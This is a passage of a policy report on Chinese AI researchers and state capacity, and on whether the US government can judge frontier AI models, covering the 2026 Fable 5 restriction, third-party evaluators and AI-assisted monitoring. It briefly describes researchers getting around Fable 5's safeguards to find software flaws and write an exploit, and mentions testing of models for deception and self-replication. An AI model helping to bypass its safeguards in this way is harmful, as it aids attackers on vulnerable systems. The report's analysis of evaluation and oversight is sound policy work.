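More Chinese researchers are also returning home after studying abroad. Among Chinese NeurIPS authors with foreign graduate degrees, the share back in China rose from 12 percent in 2019 to 28 percent in 2025. Returns have risen across science. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* cites a Stanford study of 1.2 million scholars in which the number returning to China each year rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. The number of Chinese scientists abroad also grew a lot over those years, so the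 rate of return rose much less.

The 28 percent is consistent with the 87 percent who stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang followed people who were in the United States before the pandemic and the worst of the visa disputes, and many of them had professorships or senior company jobs by 2025. Someone who finished a doctorate in 2024 has less to give up by leaving. Early-career researchers who had gone back told The Economist that the job market, interesting work and being near family outweighed the long hours at Chinese companies, though some still thought America had the stronger research environment.

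American policy has pushed in the same direction. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identify as Chinese, 42 percent said they felt racially profiled by the US government. In 2025 Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' ties to China.

Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89 percent since 2017, including a drop of 80 percent in the last year. This much-quoted figure is consistent with the decline, but it provides little evidence about Chinese researchers either way, because the data come from Zeki, which doesn't cover talent in China.

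It is also unclear what fell by 89 percent. The only series on movement in the same chapter is net flow, whose 12-month rolling average dropped from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. If the 89 percent figure refers to net flow, some of the decline could come from more people leaving rather than fewer arriving. The United States was still gaining people in 2025, and both net flow figures are tiny compared with the more than 220,000 people Zeki counts there.

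American companies still depend heavily on Chinese researchers, who made up 19 percent of AI researchers in US industry in the payroll data for 2011–2021. The Economist found that 15 percent of the 483 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university. The credits include marketing and design staff, so the share among researchers could well be higher.

### Passports and exit approvals

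In May 2026, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that top AI staff at private Chinese firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed government approval before going abroad (Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026)). Employers were asking leading engineers to hand in their passports, a practice that began at DeepSeek, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*.

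Beijing had long restricted foreign travel by executives of state-owned companies, scientists in sensitive fields and some senior academics. Extending these restrictions to private companies makes sense if that is where the expertise is. According to a September Bloomberg report summarized in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a considerable share of China's elite AI specialists developed their skills after ChatGPT appeared, mainly at large technology companies or start-ups.

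By September, the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval even for short trips, according to *怕都跑去美國？* by the Taiwanese reporter 黃 (2026), who drew partly on Bloomberg. This wasn't a blanket ban, and it was unclear whether it applied to the families of everyone under restriction.

All of this comes from anonymous sources, and nobody has published a list or a count of the people affected. The written rules are easier to check, but they are about something slightly different:

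- Outbound investment rules in force since July 1, 2026 restrict "dispatching technical personnel across borders", according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*.
- Exit regulations in force since September 15 let the government stop citizens from leaving if they break export control or technology transfer rules in ways that could endanger industrial or technological security.
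- Under Article 4 of the same regulations, people who commit offenses abroad that endanger national security can lose the right to leave for six months to three years after they return. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Weekly Brief* (2026) notes that officials judge these cases by what the person did overseas.

None of these rules requires an AI researcher who has done nothing wrong to ask permission for a holiday. The approvals Bloomberg described seem to rest on informal instructions, which officials can extend or drop without announcing it. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, said outsiders will learn how China uses the exit regulations only "after there are cases of implementation" (The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)).

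The controls could easily backfire. Bloomberg suggested that ambitious researchers may decide to leave early in their careers, before they are important enough to need approval. Chinese professors at American universities who are thinking of going home also have to consider whether they will be able to leave again. It is too early to see either effect in data on where people work.

### The state laboratories

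China has large public laboratories that train models. Three of the best known are the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Local governments paid for much of their growth, with support from the central government.

BAAI, which opened in 2018, was near the front of the field for a while. In June 2021 it presented Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. By BAAI's account, about 100 scientists worked on it. Many had their main jobs at Tsinghua and other universities. Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who led the project, also co-founded Zhipu. Yang Zhilin worked on Wu Dao before he started Moonshot.

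BAAI brought together people who later left to build two of China's leading AI companies. The laboratory was very effective at creating companies, but it did not give the state its own frontier researchers.

Pengcheng Laboratory, also founded in 2018, has contributed computing power as much as researchers. In 2021, Huawei used the laboratory's large computing cluster, built with Huawei chips, to train PanGu-α, a language model with 200 billion parameters. Researchers from Huawei, the laboratory and Peking University wrote the paper describing the model. The laboratory's director, Gao Wen, is a Peking University professor.

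Of the three, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, founded in 2020, looks most like a company research group. Its leaders have come from industry, and it has kept releasing its own family of models, InternLM. Its first director, Tang Xiao'ou, was a professor in Hong Kong who founded the facial recognition company SenseTime. Zhou Bowen, who had run AI research at the online retailer JD.com and founded a start-up, took over after Tang died in December 2023.

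The number of AI researchers at the three laboratories is hard to determine. Their own totals can include full-time staff, professors who keep their university posts and doctoral students in joint programs. Pengcheng also works on networks and other computing, so its total would overstate its number of AI researchers, just as the US Energy Department's total of 40,000 technical staff does. No one has published a turnover rate, and the evidence on whether leading people stay is limited to a few famous founders, since news reports tend to miss people who stay.

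### Who tests Chinese models

Companies have to register chatbots and similar services with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering them to the public. The rules took effect in August 2023, and the regulator says it had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

The developer does most of the testing. Under a technical standard issued in 2024, it has to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including subversion, discrimination and false information. Reviewers then draw at least 1,000 of the questions, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers have to be acceptable. The model also has to decline at least 95 percent of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. It can decline no more than 5 percent of another set that it should answer, which stops developers from passing by making a model refuse everything.

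Officials check the results themselves. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that the regulator's staff were asking questions, many of them about politics, to test models from ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and others. An employee at one company in Hangzhou said that its model failed the first time for unclear reasons, and that passing took months of guessing and adjusting.

This process is demanding, but it requires different expertise from the work of the British and American testing institutes. A censor can judge whether an answer about Xi Jinping is acceptable without knowing how its developer trained the model or how to break into a power company's network. There is no good public estimate of how many people at the regulator have those technical skills.

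The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, is more technical. It runs safety benchmarks for language models and drafts standards. Its staff work on everything from 5G to industrial policy, so its total headcount is also a poor guide to how many of them test AI. Companies also have a commercial reason to cooperate with it, because a good result helps them sell their products.

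China's nearest counterpart to UK AISI, at least formally, is the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025. It is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, BAAI, CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It represents China at international meetings, but at its launch it had no testing staff of its own comparable to UK AISI's.

The members can do serious testing, however. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a study of Chinese and American models that covered frontier risks such as hacking, biological weapons, deception and self-replication. The laboratory found that no model had crossed its "red lines", although several needed closer watching in some areas. The British and American institutes study much the same risks. The laboratory's researchers also build models, which gives them relevant experience but means that the laboratory is evaluating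 its own models and those of its competitors.

### The military's researchers and suppliers

The Chinese military has uniformed AI researchers, mainly at the Academy of Military Sciences in Beijing and the National University of Defense Technology in Changsha. The best public headcount is from 2019, when the analyst Gregory Allen reported that two new military centers in Beijing, one for AI and one for unmanned systems, each had more than 100 research staff. Even if it was accurate, that count is seven years old and probably out of date.

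In 2024, Reuters reported on a paper by a group that included researchers from two institutes of China's Academy of Military Sciences. They had adapted an early version of Llama, a model that Meta lets anyone download, to answer intelligence questions, using about 100,000 records of military dialogue. The project was small, and the model was already well behind the frontier. The paper shows that the military can adapt an existing model, which many graduate students can also do, but not that it can train one. Any serious work would probably be secret, so published papers may well understate what the military can do.

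The Chinese military depends on outside suppliers for most of its equipment. Researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found 343 contracts for AI equipment among about 66,000 procurement records from 2020. They estimated that the military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. Most of the suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010, and a minority were large state-owned arms makers.

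CSET repeated this kind of analysis in 2025 using 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts awarded in 2023 and 2024. Nearly three-quarters of the 338 organizations that had won at least two contracts were companies that reported no state ownership. The military also draws on civilian universities, especially seven run by the industry ministry that have long trained engineers for the defense industry.

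These studies count only contracts that the military chose to announce, so they miss secret ones. They also count a notice for a small batch of translation software the same as one for a targeting system. The spending estimate is even rougher because it extrapolates from incomplete records. But the dependence on private suppliers appears in both periods, and it resembles the Pentagon's arrangements more than one might expect given China's policy of "military-civil fusion". The public record contains no good evidence that leading researchers at DeepSeek or Moonshot work on weapons, voluntarily or otherwise.

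### Can Beijing direct researchers it doesn't employ?

China's government has many ways to influence AI companies, and people often assume it doesn't need its own frontier researchers because it can tell the companies' researchers what to do.

| Lever | Recent use | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Travel approval | Leading staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek | Anonymous sources |
| Exit bans | Regulations of September 2026 | Published rules |
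| Blocking a sale | Meta's purchase of Manus | Press reports |
| Registration | Chatbots and similar services | Published rules |
| Investigation | DeepSeek and Moonshot, September 2026 | Press report |
| Money and computing | Support for open-weight models | Policy research |

The Manus case is the clearest success. Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders that makes an AI agent, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and Meta later agreed to buy it for about $2 billion. According to InternetUA's summary of a Bloomberg report, Beijing eventually made Meta undo the deal, then took steps to limit American investment in companies with sensitive technology. The government could do this even though Manus had already left China, partly because people who leave usually still have family, colleagues or assets there.

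But undoing a purchase is a veto, and officials could use it without understanding how an AI agent works. They only had to know about the sale and dislike it. The veto also doesn't mean that the engineers came home or changed what they were working on.

Chinese authorities can't always get a company to achieve what they want. After the success of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025, they encouraged the company to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's, the Financial Times reported that August, citing people familiar with the matter. Huawei sent a team of engineers to help, but DeepSeek couldn't complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's only for running the finished model. The problems delayed the model's release by months.

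DeepSeek seems to have tried to comply, but the chips and their software weren't good enough for the job, and putting pressure on its researchers wouldn't have fixed that quickly. Officials who had trained large models themselves might have seen the problem coming. They might also have seen it and pushed anyway, because they considered building up a domestic chip industry worth a delay to one model.

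Support for open-weight models falls between these two cases. Meinhardt and Nong (2025) judge in *Beyond DeepSeek* that government support played a substantial role in the models' success but was not the only cause. Companies also had commercial reasons to release their weights, such as winning users abroad who might not trust a Chinese company's own service. It is therefore hard to tell whether the government directed these companies or encouraged them to do what they already wanted to do.

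The investigation in September 2026 suggests that even finding out what companies are doing is difficult. The cyberspace regulator was checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had been passing their users' requests to Anthropic's Claude, according to a Gizmodo report that InternetUA cites. The suspicion may be wrong, but if it is right, two of China's most closely watched AI companies, one of which was collecting its engineers' passports, had been sending Chinese users' questions to an American model.

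## Whether governments can judge or direct frontier AI without their own researchers

The US government intervened in the release of several frontier models in 2026 but has said little about who judged whether they were safe. For some of these decisions, nobody has publicly identified the people who did the technical work.

| Decision | Who assessed the model | Basis for the assessment |
|---|---|---|
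| Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview, April | Anthropic, then UK AISI | Tests of hacking ability |
| Government restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 12 | Amazon researchers; no government assessor named | A report of one way around Fable 5's safeguards |
| OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 at the government's request, June 26 | Not disclosed | OpenAI's preview of the model's capabilities |
| Government lifts the restrictions on Anthropic, June 30 | Anthropic and the Commerce Department's testing center | Comparisons with other models, tests of new safeguards |
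| Government clears GPT-5.6, July 8 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

### Who did the technical work

In April, Anthropic itself warned about Mythos Preview, and UK AISI's tests supported the warning within a week. The US government was less prepared. IFP reports that the White House hurriedly set up a task force, while the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives to an impromptu meeting. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend critical infrastructure such as power grids, still couldn't use Mythos weeks after its release. IFP doesn't explain why. Anthropic may not have offered access, or officials may have been slow to arrange it, and hiring more researchers would not have fixed either problem.

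President Trump's executive order of June 2 created a more regular way for the government to get access to models up to 30 days before their release. It assigns the classified tests to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, which only have to consult NIST, according to *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley. The Commerce Department's testing center, part of NIST, was already testing models before release, and Anthropic and OpenAI had been giving it models since 2024, as the James Madison Institute points out. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) nevertheless calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with pre-deployment evaluation. The order gave the center a supporting role, although it is the civilian team with the most public experience of testing frontier models. The NSA probably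 knows more about hacking, but outsiders can't tell how many of its staff understand AI models.

The new tests were not ready in time for the June decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists several of the order's tasks as due on July 2. According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finished its framework for early access in early August and declined to publish it. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear in October which models the framework covered.

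On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for general use, while only selected partners could use Mythos 5, for cyber defense. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either one, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the national security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

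The concern came from a report by researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models. They had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same flaws, and all the models it tested could produce the same exploit. The eight models it names include Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 barely reduced what attackers could do.

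On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick partly relented, writing that work with Anthropic had yielded "significant progress" and that the company could release Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time. The Commerce Department's center tested both the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

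Much less is known about GPT-5.6. OpenAI said it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities, and that officials had asked the company to release the model first to a small group of trusted partners. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress describes both decisions but doesn't name anyone in government who assessed the model, or the standard they applied.

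### Power without judgment

The government needed only a letter to stop Fable 5. Judging the model required comparing it with other models, which a few competent people with access to all of them could probably have done within days. No public evidence shows that anyone in government made that comparison before June 12.

Officials may have had classified reasons to worry, and the public account of the technical dispute comes mostly from Anthropic. Stopping a model on weak evidence can also be sensible, because a mistaken halt costs a company some sales and inconveniences its customers, whereas nobody can undo an attack. But this argument best supports a short halt while experts check the evidence, and Anthropic's customers were without Fable 5 for almost three weeks.

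The government did have some experts to consult. Before the launch, US officials, UK AISI and several private organizations had together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards. None had found a *universal jailbreak*, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behavior at once. Either the people who ordered the restrictions didn't ask these testers, or they heard from them and disagreed. A larger technical staff would not help much if officials can ignore it when deciding.

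A technical finding can also show that a decision was made in good faith. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June 12 decision "entirely arbitrary" and observes that outsiders couldn't tell whether the administration was worried about safety or trying to hurt Anthropic, because the two were already in a dispute. A published assessment by the government's own testers, even with the dangerous details removed, would have made the motive easier to judge.

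According to DW, the Commerce Department can still reimpose the restrictions on these models, and Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on rules for future models. These conditions give officials more information, but officials need someone who can understand it.

### Which tasks a government can buy or borrow

Evaluating and directing a frontier model involves at least six tasks, and a government needs its own experts more for some than for others.

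| Task | Who else can do it | What the government still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | Advisers can suggest them | Decide which dangers matter most |
| Getting access | Nobody, unless the developer agrees or the law requires it | Negotiate access and protect the model from theft |
| Running tests | Contractors, universities, third-party evaluators | Check that the tests suit the question |
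| Interpreting results | Evaluators, in part | Tell a weak model from a badly designed test |
| Checking a company's claims | Evaluators with enough access | Decide whether the evaluator is right |
| Ordering changes | Developers can design them | Decide whether a change is enough and worth its cost |

A government needs only a few people to choose research questions, but they have to be good. At DARPA, about 100 program managers direct research by thousands of outsiders. Some questions concern only the government, such as IFP's example of whether AI systems already running on classified government networks have flaws that an enemy could exploit. Companies have little reason to answer that question unless someone pays them to.

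The choice of which models to test also takes judgment. Developers can greatly improve a model after training with little extra computing, so a rule based only on the computing power used in training could miss some capable models. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* therefore argues that a computing threshold should only be a first screen, and that officials should also test for dangerous abilities, look for important changes after training, collect reports of incidents and update the criteria. Clerical staff could apply the threshold, but the other tasks need technical staff or someone to stand in for them.

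Tests are the easiest part of an evaluation for a government to buy. The Commerce Department's center already uses tests that universities built, and IFP would assign few of the center's staff to measuring models' general abilities because companies do this well. Interpreting the results is harder to buy. IFP notes that evaluators may have to try many tools and instructions to find out what a model can really do, then read hundreds of pages of its reasoning. They also have to check whether the model failed because the question was wrong. A contractor can write all this up, but an official who has never done this work will have trouble noticing what the contractor left out.

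Ordering a change involves trade-offs that the developer and the public may judge differently. Anthropic says its new classifier blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one did. If 100 out of a million requests are malicious, a classifier that catches 99 percent of those but also blocks 1 percent of the harmless ones will block 99 malicious requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. About 99 percent of the requests it blocks will therefore be harmless. That may be worthwhile if the 99 malicious requests could have led to attacks on banks, but not if any free model would have answered them.

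Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are developing a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. The draft scores how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first of these. A scale like this would have been useful to officials in June. But the companies writing it will also be subject to it, so a government would need people who could tell if a category was too lenient.

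### More staff inside government

The strongest argument for in-house staff is that a government needs immediate advice, sometimes on questions it can't share, from people who work only for it. IFP says briefings to policymakers are infrequent because there are too few experts to give them, and that companies keep much of what they know about frontier models secret. Permanent staff can also compare several companies' models over years, as UK AISI has done with open-weight models.

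Even the $84 million version of the center, described earlier, would rely partly on work done by others. IFP deliberately keeps its staffing estimates low for research on backdoors and attacks because outsiders can do much of it. It also expects other agencies to help build tests for nuclear, chemical and biological dangers.

IFP expects most of the engineering to come early, with staff then free to move to other work, because tests "can run for many years before needing major updates". This assumption looks too optimistic, since UK AISI has had to replace its simulated networks with harder ones within months. If that is typical, the center would need test builders permanently, and IFP's estimate could be too low.

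*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, from the Federation of American Scientists, recommends an even more ambitious center, with 80 to 150 technical staff and $67 million to $155 million a year, after $155 million to $275 million in setup costs. Much of the setup would involve a small but extremely secure computing facility. It would need that security because some tests require a model's weights, and foreign spies would target any weights the government stored. The facility might need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

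Governments have good reason to start building secure facilities for model weights early, since they can't build one in the weeks before a model's release. Hiring researchers is not enough, because developers have a legitimate reason to refuse to hand over weights that the government can't protect.

For now the federal government is losing people. *Greg Barbaccia to return to Palantir after leaving government* (Robles, DiMolfetta and Kelley, 2026) reports that thousands of technologists have left. Most of them were probably not AI researchers, but an agency can't easily run a testing laboratory without good engineers and security staff either. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argues that any collective effort on AI has to include rebuilding federal expertise.

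### A laboratory run by a contractor

A federally funded research center would avoid civil service rules and, unlike a company, would have no product to sell. The Federation of American Scientists says that many industry researchers can't publish their work or choose their own questions. A public laboratory could let them do both. It could also do long-term research, which a testing center tends to drop whenever a new model arrives.

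NASA has such an arrangement with the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology runs. NASA decided to send a new rover to Mars, and the laboratory built Perseverance and ran the mission. The federation cites experts who think the best government sponsors decide what they want to learn and let the laboratory work out how to learn it.

Under federal rules, an agency that creates such a center must still show that it has enough expertise to evaluate the center's work. The federation wants the Commerce Department's existing testing center to help oversee the new one and to exchange staff with it frequently. So a contractor-run laboratory could do much of the work of a large in-house staff, but the agency would still need a small expert staff of its own.

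The federation acknowledges that the Energy Department increased oversight of its laboratories after complaints about how it managed them, and then faced complaints about micromanagement. It also acknowledges that agencies have renewed contracts without clearly considering alternatives, and that some centers have drifted from their original purpose.

The more immediate problem is that such centers take about 18 months to set up. If the government had announced an AI laboratory when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it would not be ready until about October 2027. The federation suggests starting with a smaller version, with dozens of staff and a budget of a few tens of millions of dollars. That would probably be quicker, and would show whether researchers want to work there before Congress pays for the full laboratory.

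### Third-party evaluators

Third-party evaluators are organizations that test models and are separate from both the developer and the government. They can hire people of any nationality, pay more than the civil service, and work for several governments at once. A government can compare results from several evaluators. They are also harder for a president to silence than an agency whose director the president can dismiss.

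Outsiders can help evaluate a frontier model, as they did with Anthropic's Fable 5. Private organizations helped test its safeguards before the launch. Researchers at Amazon, which is a business partner of Anthropic and not a professional evaluator, found the bypass that led to the June restrictions, and Anthropic then fixed it.

The tests before launch depended on Anthropic's cooperation, however, and a less willing developer could have refused them. Anthropic's June 12 statement also gives only the combined result. It doesn't name the private organizations or describe what each one found, so readers can't tell whether any of them had reservations. A law that required developers to give approved evaluators access, and required the evaluators to publish their findings, would solve much of this problem. The government would still need some expertise to choose the evaluators well.

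Officials also have to decide what to do with an evaluator's findings. In June, Anthropic accepted that the Amazon technique worked but denied that it was dangerous, so a second report confirming the technique would not have settled the dispute. Someone still had to decide whether the weakness justified withdrawing the model, a decision that evaluators can inform but have no authority to make.

An evaluator that depends on developers for contracts has a reason not to offend them, and even one with charitable funding depends on them for access. A government could pay evaluators itself and assign them to companies, so that developers could not choose lenient ones.

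### How the FAA relied on Boeing

Aircraft certification is the best-known American case of a government relying on a company's own engineers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees make many of the technical judgments about whether an aircraft meets the agency's safety rules. When Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees worked in this program, and an FAA office of just over 40 people oversaw them.

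Boeing gave the MAX new software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down by moving part of the tail. An early version could move that part by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later extended the software to low-speed flight and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, but key FAA staff didn't learn of the change. The software could also act on a reading from a single sensor. False readings set it off on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died.

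The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, examined the plane's certification in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). It concluded that delegating work to a manufacturer doesn't in itself make aircraft less safe, provided the FAA stays sufficiently involved. But the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's certification plans for it were adequate.

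The FAA had the legal power it needed, since no airline could fly the plane without its approval, and it had many capable engineers. But it lacked knowledge of one system that had changed during development, and it had left much of the checking to the company that made the change. Something similar could easily happen with an AI model, because a developer can keep changing it after an evaluator has tested it.

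Defenders of delegation can fairly reply that flying became extremely safe while manufacturers did much of this work. Congress kept the system after the crashes and strengthened the FAA's oversight of it in 2020. The FAA could not realistically have hired another 1,500 engineers to repeat Boeing's work, and those engineers would have known the aircraft less well than Boeing's staff.

Delegating safely would be harder in AI, however. Aircraft makers have to meet detailed written requirements, many based on investigations of earlier crashes. No comparable requirements exist for frontier models, so a company's engineers would decide what counts as safe as well as whether their model qualifies. The aviation precedent suggests that a government can delegate most testing but needs enough of its own experts to know which parts to check itself.

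### Company self-policing

Developers know their models best and employ far more people who can test them than any government does. Anthropic says it moved staff from other teams in the month before it launched Fable 5 to double the number working on cyber safeguards. A company can also fix a problem as soon as it finds one. The James Madison Institute argues that developers could share models with important new abilities with the Commerce Department's center a few weeks before release, which would need no new law. It fears that a formal checkpoint would eventually become a political weapon.

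That fear is reasonable, and the Center for American Progress, which wants stronger rules, largely shares it. It points out that under the unpublished framework, an administration could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse it to the other. War on the Rocks draws the opposite conclusion from the Anthropic episode, arguing that the voluntary approach is failing and that the country needs the kind of body the June order was written to avoid.

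In September, Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. ABC News reported in November that the administration still hadn't said how it would monitor whether companies were keeping their promises. Without monitoring, the pact adds little to what the companies would have done anyway.

Reporting duties would strengthen self-policing. California's law requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, less than the average OpenAI employee received in stock in 2025, so fear of bad publicity probably matters more to companies than the fine. The state also needs someone to read the reports and recognize when an incident is more serious than the company thinks.

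Liability rules would require less government expertise in advance. If developers had to pay for the harm their models caused, they would have a reason to find dangers that no official had thought of. Insurers might also hire their own experts and charge careless companies more. Liability works best for fairly common harms that courts can trace to a particular model.

Liability works much less well for catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $5 trillion of damage, and its developer is worth $900 billion. The expected harm to the public is $5 billion, but the developer's expected loss is at most $900 million. The developer therefore has a financial reason to spend only up to $900 million on prevention, less than a fifth of what would be worthwhile for society. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, but few insurers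 could cover $5 trillion either.

### AI tools for a small team

AI could let a small government team do much more. Suppose an evaluation includes 1,000 attempts at tasks, and each produces 200 pages of a model's reasoning. Someone who read 300 pages a day would need 667 working days to read them all. An AI system could read everything in hours and flag unusual cases, and a person could check a 1 percent sample in about a week.

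The Commerce Department's center has already used an automated system to search for attacks on GLM-5.2. AI tools could also have helped with the comparison needed for Fable 5 in June, which mostly involved giving several models the same code and reading their answers.

But checking a sample mainly catches common mistakes. If the AI reader overlooks the one attempt in 1,000 in which a model did something dangerous, a person who checks ten attempts at random has a 1 percent chance of finding it. Evaluators often care most about rare behavior, so they need other ways to test the reader, such as planting dangerous examples and counting how many it finds. Designing those tests takes experience that a small team is short of.

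The best AI tools also come from the companies under evaluation. An agency could use OpenAI's model to examine Anthropic's and vice versa, which is better than letting a model check itself, though the two might share blind spots. Nor can AI tools obtain information that a developer refuses to provide. There is good reason to think these tools could let a team of 50 do what once took 200, but much less reason to think they could let a government manage without its own researchers.

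### People who come from companies and go back

Any government that hires people with experience of frontier models will hire mostly from the companies it wants to evaluate, and some of those people will want to return. A tester who hopes to work at OpenAI next year may hesitate to write a harsh report about its model, and one who has just left OpenAI may be too quick to accept its point of view.

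Dardari (2026), in *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials*, argues that companies use the revolving door to win looser regulation and lucrative contracts. Dardari writes for the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against this kind of influence. Officials move between government and industry under both parties. Greg Barbaccia, the federal government's chief information officer under Trump, was returning to the software company Palantir in the summer of 2026. An official's return to a former employer makes it harder to dispel the suspicion that they favored it in office, though it doesn't show that they did.

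Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* followed 27 former chief AI officers, the officials responsible for how federal agencies use AI, and found that the job mostly reinforced the careers they already had. This is mildly reassuring about career officials, who don't seem to use the post mainly to move into industry, but less so about people who came from companies, who may return to their old employers.

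The study has limited relevance to testers, because twenty-seven is a small number and chief AI officers mostly manage how agencies adopt AI. Few of them would have skills that a frontier developer badly wants. Someone who has spent two years testing unreleased models from three companies is far more valuable to another developer. However, none of UK AISI's best-known former leaders is known to have gone to a frontier developer, so a return to industry is not inevitable.

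The main reply to concerns about independence is that excluding these people, as the White House did with Collin Burns, would make the government more dependent on companies, because officials without experience of frontier models would have to take developers' explanations on trust.

Short-term service also has advantages. Knowledge of frontier models goes out of date quickly, and researchers are more willing to join if they can resume their careers afterward. A government can reduce conflicts of interest by making staff sell their shares, keeping them off evaluations of former employers, and having people with different backgrounds review each report. It could also ban staff who leave from working for some time at companies they tested. But a two-year ban would cost an average OpenAI employee about $3 million in stock, and many good candidates would not accept it.

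Borrowing staff from developers is riskier. After the June dispute, Anthropic offered to have its technical staff work alongside government evaluators, to set up teams for shared government priorities, and to provide computing power for tests. An agency with 20 or 30 employees would find the offer hard to turn down. Anthropic's engineers could show evaluators how to get the most out of its models, but they would still be working for Anthropic. An agency could use them safely for technical help if its own staff chose the tests and wrote the conclusions.

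Political pressure from the White House may threaten the independence of the Commerce Department's center at least as much as companies do. A career official who depends on the government for a salary and pension can put both at risk by publishing an unwelcome result, while a researcher who could return to a well-paid job within a month has less to lose by resigning in protest.
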